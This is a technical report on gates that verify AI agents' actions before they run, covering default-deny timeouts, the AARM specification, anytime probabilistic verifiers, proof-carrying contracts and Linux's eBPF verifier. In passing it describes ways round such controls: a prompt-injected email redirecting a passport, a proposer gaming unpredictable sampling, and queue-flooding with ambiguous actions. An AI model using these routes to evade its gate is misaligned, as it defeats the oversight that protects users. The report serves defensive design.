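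Emergency access is harder to restate in this way. A doctor may need an unconscious patient's records when the computer can't confirm that she is treating him. Hospital systems often have a "break-glass" override, which opens the record, logs the access and flags it for review. Refusal could kill the patient, while wrongly opening the record would be a breach of privacy. The override also works partly because a doctor who abuses it can lose her job. That deterrent doesn't apply to an AI agent, so a designer who gives it the same override needs another way to limit abuse.

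For some medical devices, neither allowing nor refusing an action is an acceptable default. If the gate on an insulin pump can't determine whether a dose is safe, giving the dose could cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar, but giving no insulin for hours is also dangerous. The pump needs a third option, such as a background rate that a doctor has approved for that patient. Some systems have no such safe option.

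A more modest argument for default-allow is that a gate can be useful without guaranteeing anything. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* let calls through when they crash, but they still raised the small model's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, because they blocked many of the calls that broke policy. If the alternative is no gate, a default-allow gate is an improvement. But its operator should describe it as a filter and shouldn't claim that it lets only safe actions through.

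### What the AARM specification requires

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for security systems that check AI agents' actions before they take effect, makes refusal on timeout compulsory in one important case. The software company Vanta has donated the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* is now developing it, with Errico as one of four co-chairs.

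An AARM system can allow an action, deny it, modify it, send it to a human for approval or defer it. Deferral means holding the action while the system gathers more information. The system must defer in any of these cases:

- A rule depends on a fact that the session hasn't yet supplied.
- Two rules of equal priority conflict.
- The system uses a confidence score, and the score is below its threshold.

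Errico's example is an agent that starts changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window. The change may be legitimate, but the system doesn't have enough context to tell.

Errico's specification requires every deferral to have a time limit. When the limit expires, the system must deny the action by default and may not allow it just because time ran out. Errico wrote this rule for missing context rather than unfinished proofs, but it fits a gate that holds an action while its verifier works.

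The specification also says that if a later action needs a held action's output, the system must hold that one too, while unrelated actions should continue. The system must limit how many actions a session can have on hold and deny further actions beyond that limit. Without that limit, an agent that kept submitting ambiguous actions could build up an endless queue. When a deferral ends, the system must record the final decision, so an auditor can tell a denial on timeout from a denial on the merits.

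The rules are looser for an action awaiting human approval, where Errico only recommends denial on timeout. Errico also requires such an action to wait until an approval decision arrives, so a system that let it through on a timeout would be hard to defend. Still, the specification would be clearer if it prohibited this outright.

The specification is also inconsistent about what happens when the checking system is unavailable. One core requirement prohibits any fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation. Yet when the checks run inside the agent's own software, the developer may choose to fail open, and failing closed is only recommended. For agents that run on a vendor's servers, the vendor must offer denial on timeout as an option but doesn't have to make it the default. A customer who wants default-deny should therefore check the setting, then disconnect the policy service to test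 whether the agent can still act.

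## What is an interrupted proof search still worth?

When an SMT solver reaches its deadline, it usually returns only "unknown", even if it has ruled out most of the possible counterexamples. Other verifiers maintain a usable result throughout the search, so a gate can act on it whenever the deadline comes.

### Two bounds and a threshold

Let p be the probability, according to the world model, that an action violates the safety specification. An anytime verifier maintains a lower bound L and an upper bound U on p, with L ≤ p ≤ U throughout the search. It can start with L = 0 and U = 1, which are valid for any action, and then tightens them.

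Suppose the specification tolerates a violation probability of at most θ. At the deadline, the gate compares θ with the two bounds:

| Bounds | Verdict | Default-deny gate |
|---|---|---|
| U ≤ θ | Proved safe | Admits |
| L > θ | Proved unsafe | Refuses |
| L ≤ θ < U | Undecided | Refuses |

The earlier soundness argument still holds, because U ≤ θ implies p ≤ θ however early the search stopped. Designers can take θ from a risk standard or from expected losses, but they should set it before the search starts. Otherwise an operator could raise it to the value of U at the deadline.

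If a later calculation produces a worse bound, the verifier keeps the old one. Two verifiers can also work on the same action by different methods, and the gate can use the smaller U and the larger L, provided both are sound.

An undecided verdict is also more informative than before. If θ is 0.01 and the log shows U = 0.0165, an engineer knows that the verifier was close to a proof, whereas U = 0.9 suggests that it had barely started.

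### Interval iteration

The simplest anytime verifiers work on Markov models. A Markov model lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to every other in one step. Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration method bounds the probability that such a model ever reaches an unsafe state, and Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues published closely related work in 2014.

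Suppose that a grid takes some time to settle after a new setting. In each step, a line overloads with probability 0.001, the grid settles safely with probability 0.199, and it is still adjusting with probability 0.8. If x is the probability of an eventual overload from the adjusting state, then

x = 0.001 + 0.8x,

so x is 0.005. A verifier could solve this by hand, but real models can have millions of such equations. Interval iteration instead puts a guess for x into the right-hand side, calculates a new x, and repeats. It does this twice, starting once from 0 and once from 1. The first sequence rises towards the answer and gives L, and the second falls towards it and gives U.

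After k steps, the probability that the grid is still adjusting is 0.8^k. L counts only the overloads that could have happened by then, and U also counts every unfinished case as an overload:

L = 0.005 − 0.005 × 0.8^k

U = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.8^k

The table below uses θ = 0.01 and adds a second setting, whose true p is 0.02. At each step, this setting overloads a line with probability 0.004 and settles safely with probability 0.196.

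| Steps | First setting: L to U | Verdict | Second setting: L to U | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 to 0.8010 | Undecided | 0.0040 to 0.8040 | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.0030 to 0.4126 | Undecided | 0.0118 to 0.4214 | Proved unsafe |
| 20 | 0.0049 to 0.0165 | Undecided | 0.0198 to 0.0313 | Proved unsafe |
| 24 | 0.0050 to 0.0097 | Proved safe | 0.0199 to 0.0246 | Proved unsafe |

The gate can refuse the second setting after four steps, when the verifier's bounds on p are still far apart but L is already above θ. The first setting takes 24 steps. The search takes longer when p is closer to θ. If p were 0.00995, the verifier would need 45 steps, and if p were exactly 0.01, it would never decide, because L would always be below θ and U above it.

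The gate can also decide before the two bounds meet. According to *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021), interval iteration usually stops when the relative difference between the bounds is at most a small number such as 10^-3 or 10^-6. In the first setting, U falls below the threshold while it is still nearly twice L.

The upper bound matters because the older method, value iteration, computes only the rising sequence. It commonly stops when a step changes the result by less than some tolerance, but a small change doesn't mean the result is nearly right. Suppose that at each step a system becomes unsafe with probability one in two million, finishes safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Half of all runs eventually become unsafe. But the first step of value iteration changes the result from 0 to 0.0000005, so with a tolerance of one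 in a million it stops there and returns 0.0000005 as the risk. Interval iteration, which *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes as a response to this imprecision, would return a range from 0.0000005 to 0.9999995 after the same step, so the gate would refuse.

Some models need repairs before interval iteration works well. Suppose a grid operator can respond to the adjusting state in several ways, and the world model assigns no probabilities to them. The verifier then assumes the most dangerous response at every step. If one response is to wait, which leaves the grid exactly as it was, the calculation for U becomes

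U = the larger of U and 0.001 + 0.8U.

Starting from 1, the bound stays at 1, even though an operator who waits forever never causes an overload. The bound is true but useless, and a longer time budget won't improve it. Finding groups of states in which the system can stay indefinitely, and merging each group before starting, fixes this. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) confirms that both sequences reach the true probability after such preprocessing.

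That paper also deals with rounding. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so when the calculated U is 0.00999999, the true bound might be slightly above 0.01. An implementation can stay sound by rounding every calculation of L down and every calculation of U up. This moves the bounds slightly further apart, which can cause a few more false refusals.

### Real-time reachability

A moving machine's reachable set contains every position it could occupy over the next second or so. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so a verifier encloses it in boxes that may be larger than necessary. If no box touches an obstacle, then according to the model the machine can't hit one within that time.

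Bak and colleagues turned this into an anytime method in 2014. Their algorithm divides the time horizon into short steps and draws a box around the states the system could reach in each. If time remains, it starts again with steps half as long, which gives smaller boxes and fewer false alarms. Every completed pass is an over-approximation, so if the boxes from any one pass avoid all the obstacles, that pass is a proof of safety over the time horizon.

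*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested an extended version on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car received a new steering command 20 times a second. For each command, the verifier had 25 milliseconds to check the car's next second of movement. If it could not show that the command was safe, a slower, more cautious controller took over. Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture.

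The first pass used ten boxes, and each later pass doubled the number. On a laptop, the verifier averaged about five passes, and the fifth pass uses 160 boxes. A partly finished pass proves nothing, so the verifier estimated how long each new pass would take and stopped if it wouldn't fit in the remaining time. Since each pass takes about twice as long as the last, much of the budget often went unused. The laptop runs averaged about 15 milliseconds.

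Even so, the verifier missed between 0 and 2.83 percent of its deadlines in tests across two time budgets (10 and 25 milliseconds), two speeds and two computers. The team ran it on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program will get processor time, so a gate would again need a timer outside the verifier.

Musau and colleagues label a command "unsafe" when a box touches an obstacle. In this report's terms, that command is only undecided, because the boxes are over-approximations. This kind of verifier improves U but leaves L at 0. To prove a command unsafe, it would also need to find a specific path that ends in a collision.

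The collision results were mixed. The team ran three driving programs in simulation, each in 12 set-ups with five one-minute runs per set-up. Adding up their results gives the following totals:

| Driving program | Runs with a collision, no verifier | Runs with a collision, with verifier and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
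| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The gap follower, which was designed to avoid collisions, did slightly worse with the safety system than without it. With the system on, all ten of its collisions happened in two set-ups at the lowest speed, where it had none on its own. The team doesn't explain this, but in those set-ups the car was using the backup controller, which nobody had verified, more than 80 percent of the time.

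The proofs also covered only the case where the car held its current steering command for a full second and other cars kept their speed and direction. The car would actually receive a new command after 0.05 seconds. When the team extended the time horizon, the remaining collisions disappeared, but the backup controller took over much more often.

Smaller boxes can't remove real uncertainty about the car. When the team allowed for errors of up to 45 percent in the car's physical parameters, the share of time the neural network was in control fell from 80 to 38 percent. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the share fell from 77 to 2 percent. More computing time reduces the error from coarse time steps, but only better measurements can reduce the rest.

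The car experiments treat the driving program as a black box and check one command at a time. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers a competition on a more ambitious problem, in which tools verify a neural-network controller together with the machine it controls.

### Branch-and-bound on neural networks

The best verifiers for neural networks use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem whenever a bound on the network's output is too loose, as in the earlier wind farm example.

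Most of these networks contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a tiny network that calculates

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose y must not exceed 1.5. Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a maximum of 2, which proves nothing. If it splits the range at x = 0, one of the two ReLUs is always 0 in each half, and the bound falls to 1. Both halves then pass.

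Suppose the deadline comes after the verifier has checked only the negative half. The value of this partial result depends on the specification. If y must never exceed 1.5, the action is undecided, because the unchecked half could contain a violation. But if the specification allows a small probability of violation, and the world model gives a probability distribution for x, the verifier can count every unchecked input as a violation. With x spread evenly over the range, U is 0.5.

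The same calculation can make an unfinished search on a larger problem usable. If the verifier has proved pieces that together contain 99.4 percent of the probability, U is 0.006, and a gate with θ set to 0.01 can admit the action. The remaining pieces are probably the hardest and most dangerous, but that doesn't change the result, because U already counts all of their probability as unsafe.

A probabilistic specification also changes what counts as a disproof. One counterexample disproves a rule that must always hold. But if x can take any value in a range, a single bad value has probability zero, so L stays at 0 until the verifier proves that a whole piece is unsafe.

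### How often neural-network verifiers time out

The latest large comparison is *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems, with individual time limits that averaged about 140 seconds. The winning tool, a branch-and-bound verifier called α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. That left about 6 percent of the problems without a correct answer.

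Tools have made large progress on older problems. One set of 186 problems concerns small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some searches never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The competition's winner decided 2,575 problems in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but these totals are harder to compare because the main track grew from 16 problem sets to 24.

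One of the 2026 sets is close to this report's grid example. Its networks predict settings for power stations, and the verifier must show that no demand within a given range leads to a serious violation of limits on lines, generators or voltages. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of the 69 problems, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, decided 40. But the time limits averaged ten minutes, twice as long as a gate with a five-minute deadline would have.

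Timeouts were more common on networks trained to be both accurate and provably robust, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. In a preliminary run for one problem set, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six such networks. It timed out on 2,994 questions (5 percent) overall, and on 14.33 percent for the network with the most timeouts.

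These timeouts leave a wide range of possible results for each network. α,β-CROWN proved that the worst one was correct and robust on 60.28 percent of its test images. If all the timed-out images were also correct and robust, the true figure would be 74.61 percent. For a narrower version of the same network, the range is 66.04 to 72.62 percent. Because the ranges overlap, these results don't show which network is more robust.

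The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer. To gain points by guessing when it runs out of time, a tool must therefore be right more than 15 times for every mistake. Default-deny rests on similar reasoning, but the competition also penalizes a tool for wrongly calling a property violated, which for a gate only causes a false refusal.

The scoring gives no credit for an almost finished search, so we can't tell from the results how many timed-out problems a probabilistic gate could have admitted. The organisers eventually want to require certificates for the properties that tools prove, but tools don't have to supply them yet, so a gate would have to trust the whole verifier. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, another leading tool. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track.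 Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so people may soon have many fast verifiers whose code nobody has read closely, which would make certificates more important.

### Estimates that don't bound anything yet

Some verifiers produce a number that looks like U but lacks its guarantee. SobolBox, another competition entrant, samples a network's inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports a property as proved if the resulting range contains no violation. The real range may be wider, and SobolBox's developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it reported 115 proofs on the aircraft networks, and the organisers found no errors there. In 2025, however, they marked 55 of its answers as wrong or unsupported, more than for any other tool.

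In their definition of guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues accept proofs, sound upper bounds on the probability of harm, and estimated upper bounds that are "asymptotically converging with computational resources". Such an estimate would approach the right value if the verifier could run forever. They include estimates for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the harm.

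Convergence in the limit doesn't bound an estimate's error at any particular time. Value iteration converges too, and in the earlier example it put the risk at one in two million when the true risk was one in two. A developer with months of computing time might have other evidence that an estimate has settled, but a gate with five minutes usually won't. The gate's searches will also tend to fall furthest short of the time they need on the hardest questions. It should therefore treat the question as undecided when the search is unfinished, whatever the estimate is.

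The gate can still use an estimate to guide the search, for instance to choose which of several proposed actions to verify first, because a mistake there only wastes time.

### Confidence sequences

Simulation can produce valid bounds if the statistical method accounts for the fact that the gate may stop at any time. The verifier runs the action through the world model many times, with random values for wind, demand and so on, and counts the violations. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many states the model has, so this can work on models too large for interval iteration.

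An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is unsuitable because it is valid only for a number of runs chosen in advance, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains. A gate that checks the interval after every run and admits the action as soon as U falls below θ has many chances to admit it wrongly because of a lucky streak.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after each run, and the probability that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most α. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this guarantee holds under any stopping rule, including one that depends on the results so far. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but the paper gives a version that stays less than twice as wide over a very large range of sample sizes.

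One of their formulas, adjusted for results between 0 and 1, gives these bounds after t runs in which the average result is m:

m ± 0.85 × √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t)

With α at 0.05 and no violations, U is 0.065 after 1,000 runs, 0.021 after 10,000, and 0.01 after about 45,000. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when simplicity is vital, and a gate can do much better with a method designed for its particular threshold.

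The simplest such method goes back to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945. For θ = 0.01, the verifier could keep a score that starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each violation halves it. The gate admits the action if the score ever reaches 20.

If p is 0.01 or more, the score doesn't rise on average. At exactly 0.01, the expected multiplier is

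0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1,

and at any higher p it is below 1. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The gate can therefore check the score as often as it likes, and α is still 0.05.

With no violations, the score reaches 20 after 595 runs. For the first grid setting, whose true p is 0.005, reaching 20 would take about 1,900 runs on average. Interval iteration proved the same setting safe in 24 steps with no chance of error, so simulation makes sense mainly when the model is too big for exact methods.

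### The error that remains

θ limits the chance that an admitted action causes a violation, and α limits the chance that the verifier's bound is wrong. Suppose the proposer submits a particular action. If its p is at most θ, the chance that it is admitted and causes a violation is also at most θ. If its p is higher, the gate admits it with probability at most α. The chance of an admitted violation is therefore no more than the larger of θ and α. In the example, α is five times θ, so the designer should lower α to 0.01 or less before relying on the threshold.

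Errors also accumulate over many decisions. If a proposer submits the same unsafe action 20 times, and the gate starts a new test with α = 0.05 each time, the action has up to a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. The gate should instead continue the old count when it receives the same action from the same state. Confidence sequences allow this because α covers the whole sequence, however often the gate pauses it.

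The designer can divide a total error allowance among different actions. A grid gate that makes 288 decisions a day makes 105,120 a year. To keep the chance of even one invalid bound in a year below 1 percent, it would need an α of about one in ten million per decision. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so the first grid setting would need about 10,500 runs on average, a little over five times as many as before.

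The guarantee holds only if the runs are independent random draws from the world model and the proposer can't predict them. Otherwise, it could submit an action that fails only in cases the verifier won't try. The method must also be valid at finite sample sizes. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes such methods from confidence sequences that are only asymptotic, which have the same weakness as other estimates that converge in the limit. Finite-sample versions need stronger assumptions, such as known bounds on the data. A gate that counts violations has those bounds because each run can only score 0 or 1.

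Sampling also can't replace a proof about the worst case. Suppose exactly one of the 2^40 combinations of breaker positions in the earlier storm example causes an overload. A million random samples would have less than a one in a million chance of including it. If every combination is equally likely, the action is very safe and the gate can reasonably admit it. But if the world model gives no probabilities for the breakers, there is no distribution to sample from, and a million clean runs give no information about p.

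## How long should the gate wait, and who should do the searching?

The time budget doesn't affect a default-deny gate's guarantee, so choosing it is mainly a matter of weighing false refusals against delay. A longer budget reduces false refusals but holds up every action the verifier can't settle. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how solving times are distributed.

### What a longer budget buys

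Suppose an operator finishes a large batch of old searches offline, and the share still running after t seconds is

P(T ≥ t) = (0.1/t)^0.5

for any t above 0.1. The table compares this with an exponential curve that has the same timeout rate at 10 seconds.

| Budget | Unfinished, curve above | Unfinished, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10% | 10% |
| 20 s | 7% | 1% |
| 40 s | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 s | 1% | practically none |

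On the exponential curve, each extra ten seconds settles 90 percent of the searches still running. On the other curve, halving the number of timeouts takes four times the time budget, and cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times the budget. A search there that has already run for 10 seconds has a 29 percent chance of finishing in the next ten, but one that has run for 100 seconds has only about a 5 percent chance. An operator who knows only that 10 percent of searches time out therefore can't tell whether doubling the budget would help.

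The slow curve has a heavy tail. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) uses the term for distributions in which P(X > x) shrinks like x^−α, with α between 0 and 2. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Real searches can't run forever, but the average time in a log will keep jumping as new outliers arrive. Instead of the average, the operator should record the share of searches unfinished at several time budgets.

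They found such tails by running randomised solvers thousands of times on the same problem. One problem was to complete an 11-by-11 Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Half the runs finished with at most one backtrack, where the solver undoes a choice, but 0.5 percent were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetable, 80 percent finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5 percent were unfinished after a million. The runs differed only in how the solver chose among options that looked about equally good.

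They attribute this to a few critical variables that largely determine the rest. A solver that settles those first finishes quickly, but one that starts elsewhere can get stuck in an enormous region with no solutions. The earlier storm example works the same way. If the solver considers the 40 breakers in random order and the tie line comes k-th, it works through 2^k cases. At a million cases per second, the search finishes within about a second for half of all orders but takes nearly 13 days for the worst.

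### When restarting helps

A solver can exploit this by stopping early and restarting with new random choices. If a share F of runs is unfinished at the cutoff and the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs finishes is F^n. The storm search has a 70 percent chance of finishing within five minutes if the gate lets it run without restarting. If the gate restarts it about every second, the chance that ten runs all fail is about one in a thousand.

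Gomes and colleagues allowed a solver 300 backtracks in total on one Latin square. Without restarts, about 70 percent of searches failed. Restarting every four backtracks cut that to about 0.01 percent, which requires each four-backtrack run to succeed only about 12 percent of the time.

The cutoff matters a great deal. On a problem about moving packages by truck and plane, the search took an average of 1,861 backtracks with a cutoff of 16, and 13,456 with a cutoff of 250. No run succeeded with a cutoff of 2.

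In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman showed that restarting at one fixed cutoff minimises the expected time if the distribution of the solver's run times is known. If nothing is known about it, they recommend runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which can't be much worse than the best fixed cutoff. Gomes and colleagues found that this schedule often took too long in practice, and they note that it assumes unlimited time and no prior knowledge. A gate has a deadline D and a log of past searches, so it can instead choose the cutoff c that minimises F(c)^(D/c), where F(c) is the share of runs unfinished at c.

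For the heavy-tailed curve above, the best cutoff is about 0.27 seconds. But whether the gate should use it depends on where the tail comes from:

- If the curve describes repeated runs on each query, the delays are bad luck. Restarting every 0.27 seconds leaves fewer than one search in ten million unfinished after ten seconds.
- If the curve describes differences between queries, and each query takes the same time on every run, the delays come from the problems themselves. The same schedule then leaves 61 percent of searches unfinished forever, because no run ever gets past 0.27 seconds.

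The operator can find out which is closer to the truth by rerunning timed-out queries with different seeds and, because of the instability described earlier, with their lines shuffled. If some versions finish quickly, restarts should help. On a block-stacking problem where Gomes and colleagues saw no sign of a heavy tail, restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

Gomes and colleagues found heavy tails in problems that have a solution, but never in unsolvable ones. When a gate searches for a counterexample, a "solution" is an unsafe case, and a safe action is an unsolvable problem. Their results are therefore better evidence that restarts speed up disproofs than that restarts speed up proofs. The storm example shows that restarts can speed up a proof too, but only if a short proof exists and the solver can miss it. Modern solvers keep some of what they have learned when they restart,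 so they lose less work than the solvers in these experiments.

Unlike repeating a statistical test, restarting doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a sound verifier can't prove a false statement however often it tries.

### Portfolios and cascades

A portfolio runs several solvers, or several configurations of one solver, at the same time and uses the first answer. If each of three solvers times out on 10 percent of queries, and their failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1 percent. In practice, some queries are hard for every solver, so the gain is smaller. Gomes and colleagues report good results from mixing strategies whose run times have heavy tails, where one strategy may finish quickly even when another runs unusually long.

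One unsound solver makes the whole portfolio unsound, because a single false proof is enough to admit an action. This risk is real, since solvers gave wrong answers in the neural-network competition. If every solver has to produce a certificate that the same small checker verifies, an unreliable solver can waste time but can't get an unsafe action approved.

A cascade tries its fastest method first and sends any action that method can't prove safe to the next one. For the wind farm and battery, the gate could first try the simple range calculation, then split the ranges, and call a full solver only if both fail. Suppose a quick check takes 10 milliseconds and proves 90 percent of actions safe, while the solver averages 5 seconds on those actions and on the rest. Running the quick check first cuts the average from 5 seconds to about half a second, and adds only 10 milliseconds to actions that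 still need the solver.

### When should the gate stop checking?

More checking is worthwhile only if it could change the gate's decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a stopping rule for AI agents that act on stored memories. In its example, an agent has a customer's shipping address from 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably post routine documents there without checking, but it should check before posting a valuable item.

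Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the address is wrong, and refusing to ship costs £20. Checking costs £2 and gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. The expected losses are:

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship now | Check first | Refuse now |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £3 | £4.95 | £20 |
| £500 | £50 | £7.30 | £20 |
| £5,000 | £500 | £22 | £20 |

The agent should ship the £30 parcel, check before sending the £500 one, and refuse the £5,000 one without checking. Even if the check confirmed the address, there would still be a 0.6 percent chance of error, which means an expected loss of £29 on the £5,000 parcel. The agent would still refuse to send it, so the £2 spent on the check would be wasted.

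A perfectly reliable check would be worth £2 however valuable the parcel was. Sound proofs are closer to perfectly reliable, at least relative to the world model, so the main question for a proof gate is whether a proof will arrive.

Wang and colleagues' gate, AMV-Guard, recalculates the value of every remaining check after each result. When no remaining check is worth running, or the budget has run out, it lets the action proceed only if the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are both below set limits and refusing wouldn't have a lower expected loss. Otherwise it abstains. Running out of budget is therefore never a reason to allow an action. But the gate lets low-stakes actions through unchecked, which a gate that guarantees a proof for every action can't do.

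On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated tool use, AMV-Guard used 34 percent less effort on checks than a static policy with the same information. Neither let a harmful action through in the cases the gate could judge. On another benchmark, AppWorld, the core of the method let harmful actions through in 7.9 percent of cases. The rule saves effort but doesn't provide a guarantee, because it depends on estimated probabilities.

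For a proof search, a simple version of the rule needs three numbers. Let h(t) be the chance that a search that has lasted t seconds finds a proof in the next second, C the cost of a false refusal, and d the cost of another second's delay and computing. The gate should continue while

h(t) × C > d.

If the heavy-tailed curve describes searches that end in proofs, h(t) is about 0.5/t. With C at £2,000 and d at £5, the gate should give up after about 200 seconds. On the exponential curve, h stays at about 0.2, so the gate should keep searching until its deadline.

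Looking only one second ahead works when h never rises. If the solver switches to a stronger method after a minute, the rule could end the search just before it becomes worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with checks that are useless alone but decisive together. In one ToolSandbox configuration, a gate that looked one check ahead executed 17 percent of the safe actions, while one that could look two ahead executed all of them.

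### Making the proposer find the proof

So far the gate has done the searching. It can instead require the proposer to attach a certificate to every action. The gate then checks the certificate and refuses any action without a valid one. George Necula introduced this idea for software in 1997 under the name proof-carrying code.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies it to AI agents. A gate called the Airlock controls an agent's tools, and each tool call must come with a proof that it satisfies a formal contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate.

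The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the booking breaks the contract and no proof that it complies exists. The Airlock blocks the booking and returns the reason. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, and moves on to a hotel rated 8. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the same check blocks the transfer without having to recognise the email as an attack.

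The Airlock itself uses the contract, models of the tools and the information available to the agent to work out what statement the agent has to prove. If the agent wrote the statement, it could choose one that was easy to prove but irrelevant. For cases where the evidence is private, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes short cryptographic proofs that a gate may be able to check without seeing the underlying data.

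This arrangement moves the proof search, which takes an unpredictable amount of time, out of the gate. The proposer can start early, use any solver it likes, or switch to an action that is easier to prove safe. If it attempts a very hard proof, it mostly uses up its own time. The gate's budget then has to cover only checking the certificate, and the gate can limit that work by capping the certificate's size.

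The main difficulty is that the proposer may not know exactly what state the system will be in when its action takes effect. On the grid, it would have to prove a setting safe for a range of demand and wind, just as a late proof must cover a range of starting states. A subtler problem is that a proposer that must prove every action safe will tend to choose actions whose safety is easy to prove, and these may not be the most useful ones.

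### Linux's eBPF verifier

The eBPF verifier in Linux illustrates both arrangements. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as networking and security monitoring. A faulty program there could crash or compromise the whole machine, so the kernel loads one only if the verifier can prove that the program uses memory safely and always terminates.

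The verifier's budget limits the number of instructions it examines, not its running time. It follows the paths through a program, skipping branches when it can show that an earlier check already covers them. According to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023), a program could originally have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier would examine at most 32,768. A short program can exceed the second limit because 15 independent branches in a row create 32,768 paths.

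*bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size* (Starovoitov, 2019) raised the limit on examined instructions to one million, starting with Linux 5.2. Other changes had made the verifier so much faster that a typical machine could examine a million instructions in a tenth of a second. Previously, specially crafted programs could make it run for several seconds. The higher limit let the verifier accept more programs without weakening what it had to prove about each one.

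Users had already found ways around the old size limit. Starovoitov describes applications that compiled a program, tried to load it, and kept shrinking it until the kernel accepted it. Others split one program into a chain of up to 32 smaller ones.

Programs could still hit the new cap. In the cover letter to the same patches, Starovoitov warned that the verifier's "brute force algorithm" meant large programs could easily reach a million instructions. *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* explains that the verifier also works through simple loops one iteration at a time, so it can hit the cap on programs that a better method would accept. Small edits can also create much more work for the verifier. Borkmann, another kernel developer, reported that a single branch near the start of a program could force the verifier to recheck everything after it, and that some programs that loaded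 before Linux 4.11 hit the limits on later versions.

Many false refusals are unrelated to the cap. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes n bytes and the second gets the remaining 800 − n, so together they always fit. But the verifier tracks the second record's position and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, and calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600. This is the same loss of information as in the earlier wind farm example, and a larger budget wouldn't fix it.

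Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 refusals from public reports and test suites. In 44 of them, the source code was correct and the fault lay with the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). People mostly report refusals that puzzle them, so these figures don't give the verifier's overall rate of false refusals.

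The same team found that better explanations help the proposer repair refused programs. One of the language models they tested, with 27 billion parameters, fixed 22 of 75 programs on its first attempt using the verifier's raw log, and 38 when it got a diagnosis of where the proof failed instead.

### A solver outside the kernel

Sun and Su (2025), in *Prove It to the Kernel*, added proposer-supplied certificates to the eBPF verifier. Their system is a cascade. The ordinary verifier runs first, and only if it gets stuck on a particular check does the kernel ask for help. It then:

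1. traces back through the instructions that led to the failed check;
2. writes an exact formula that is true only if the program can really reach that point and do something unsafe;
3. pauses and sends the formula to a program outside the kernel, where the solver cvc5 searches for a proof that it can never be true; and
4. checks the returned proof and, if it is valid, continues with the more precise information.

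The kernel therefore benefits from a solver with more than 500,000 lines of code but has to trust only a checker of about 5,000 lines. In a proposal to add the system to Linux, Sun (2025) reports that the system accepted 403 (79 percent) of 512 programs that the ordinary verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and even the largest took less than about three seconds to check.

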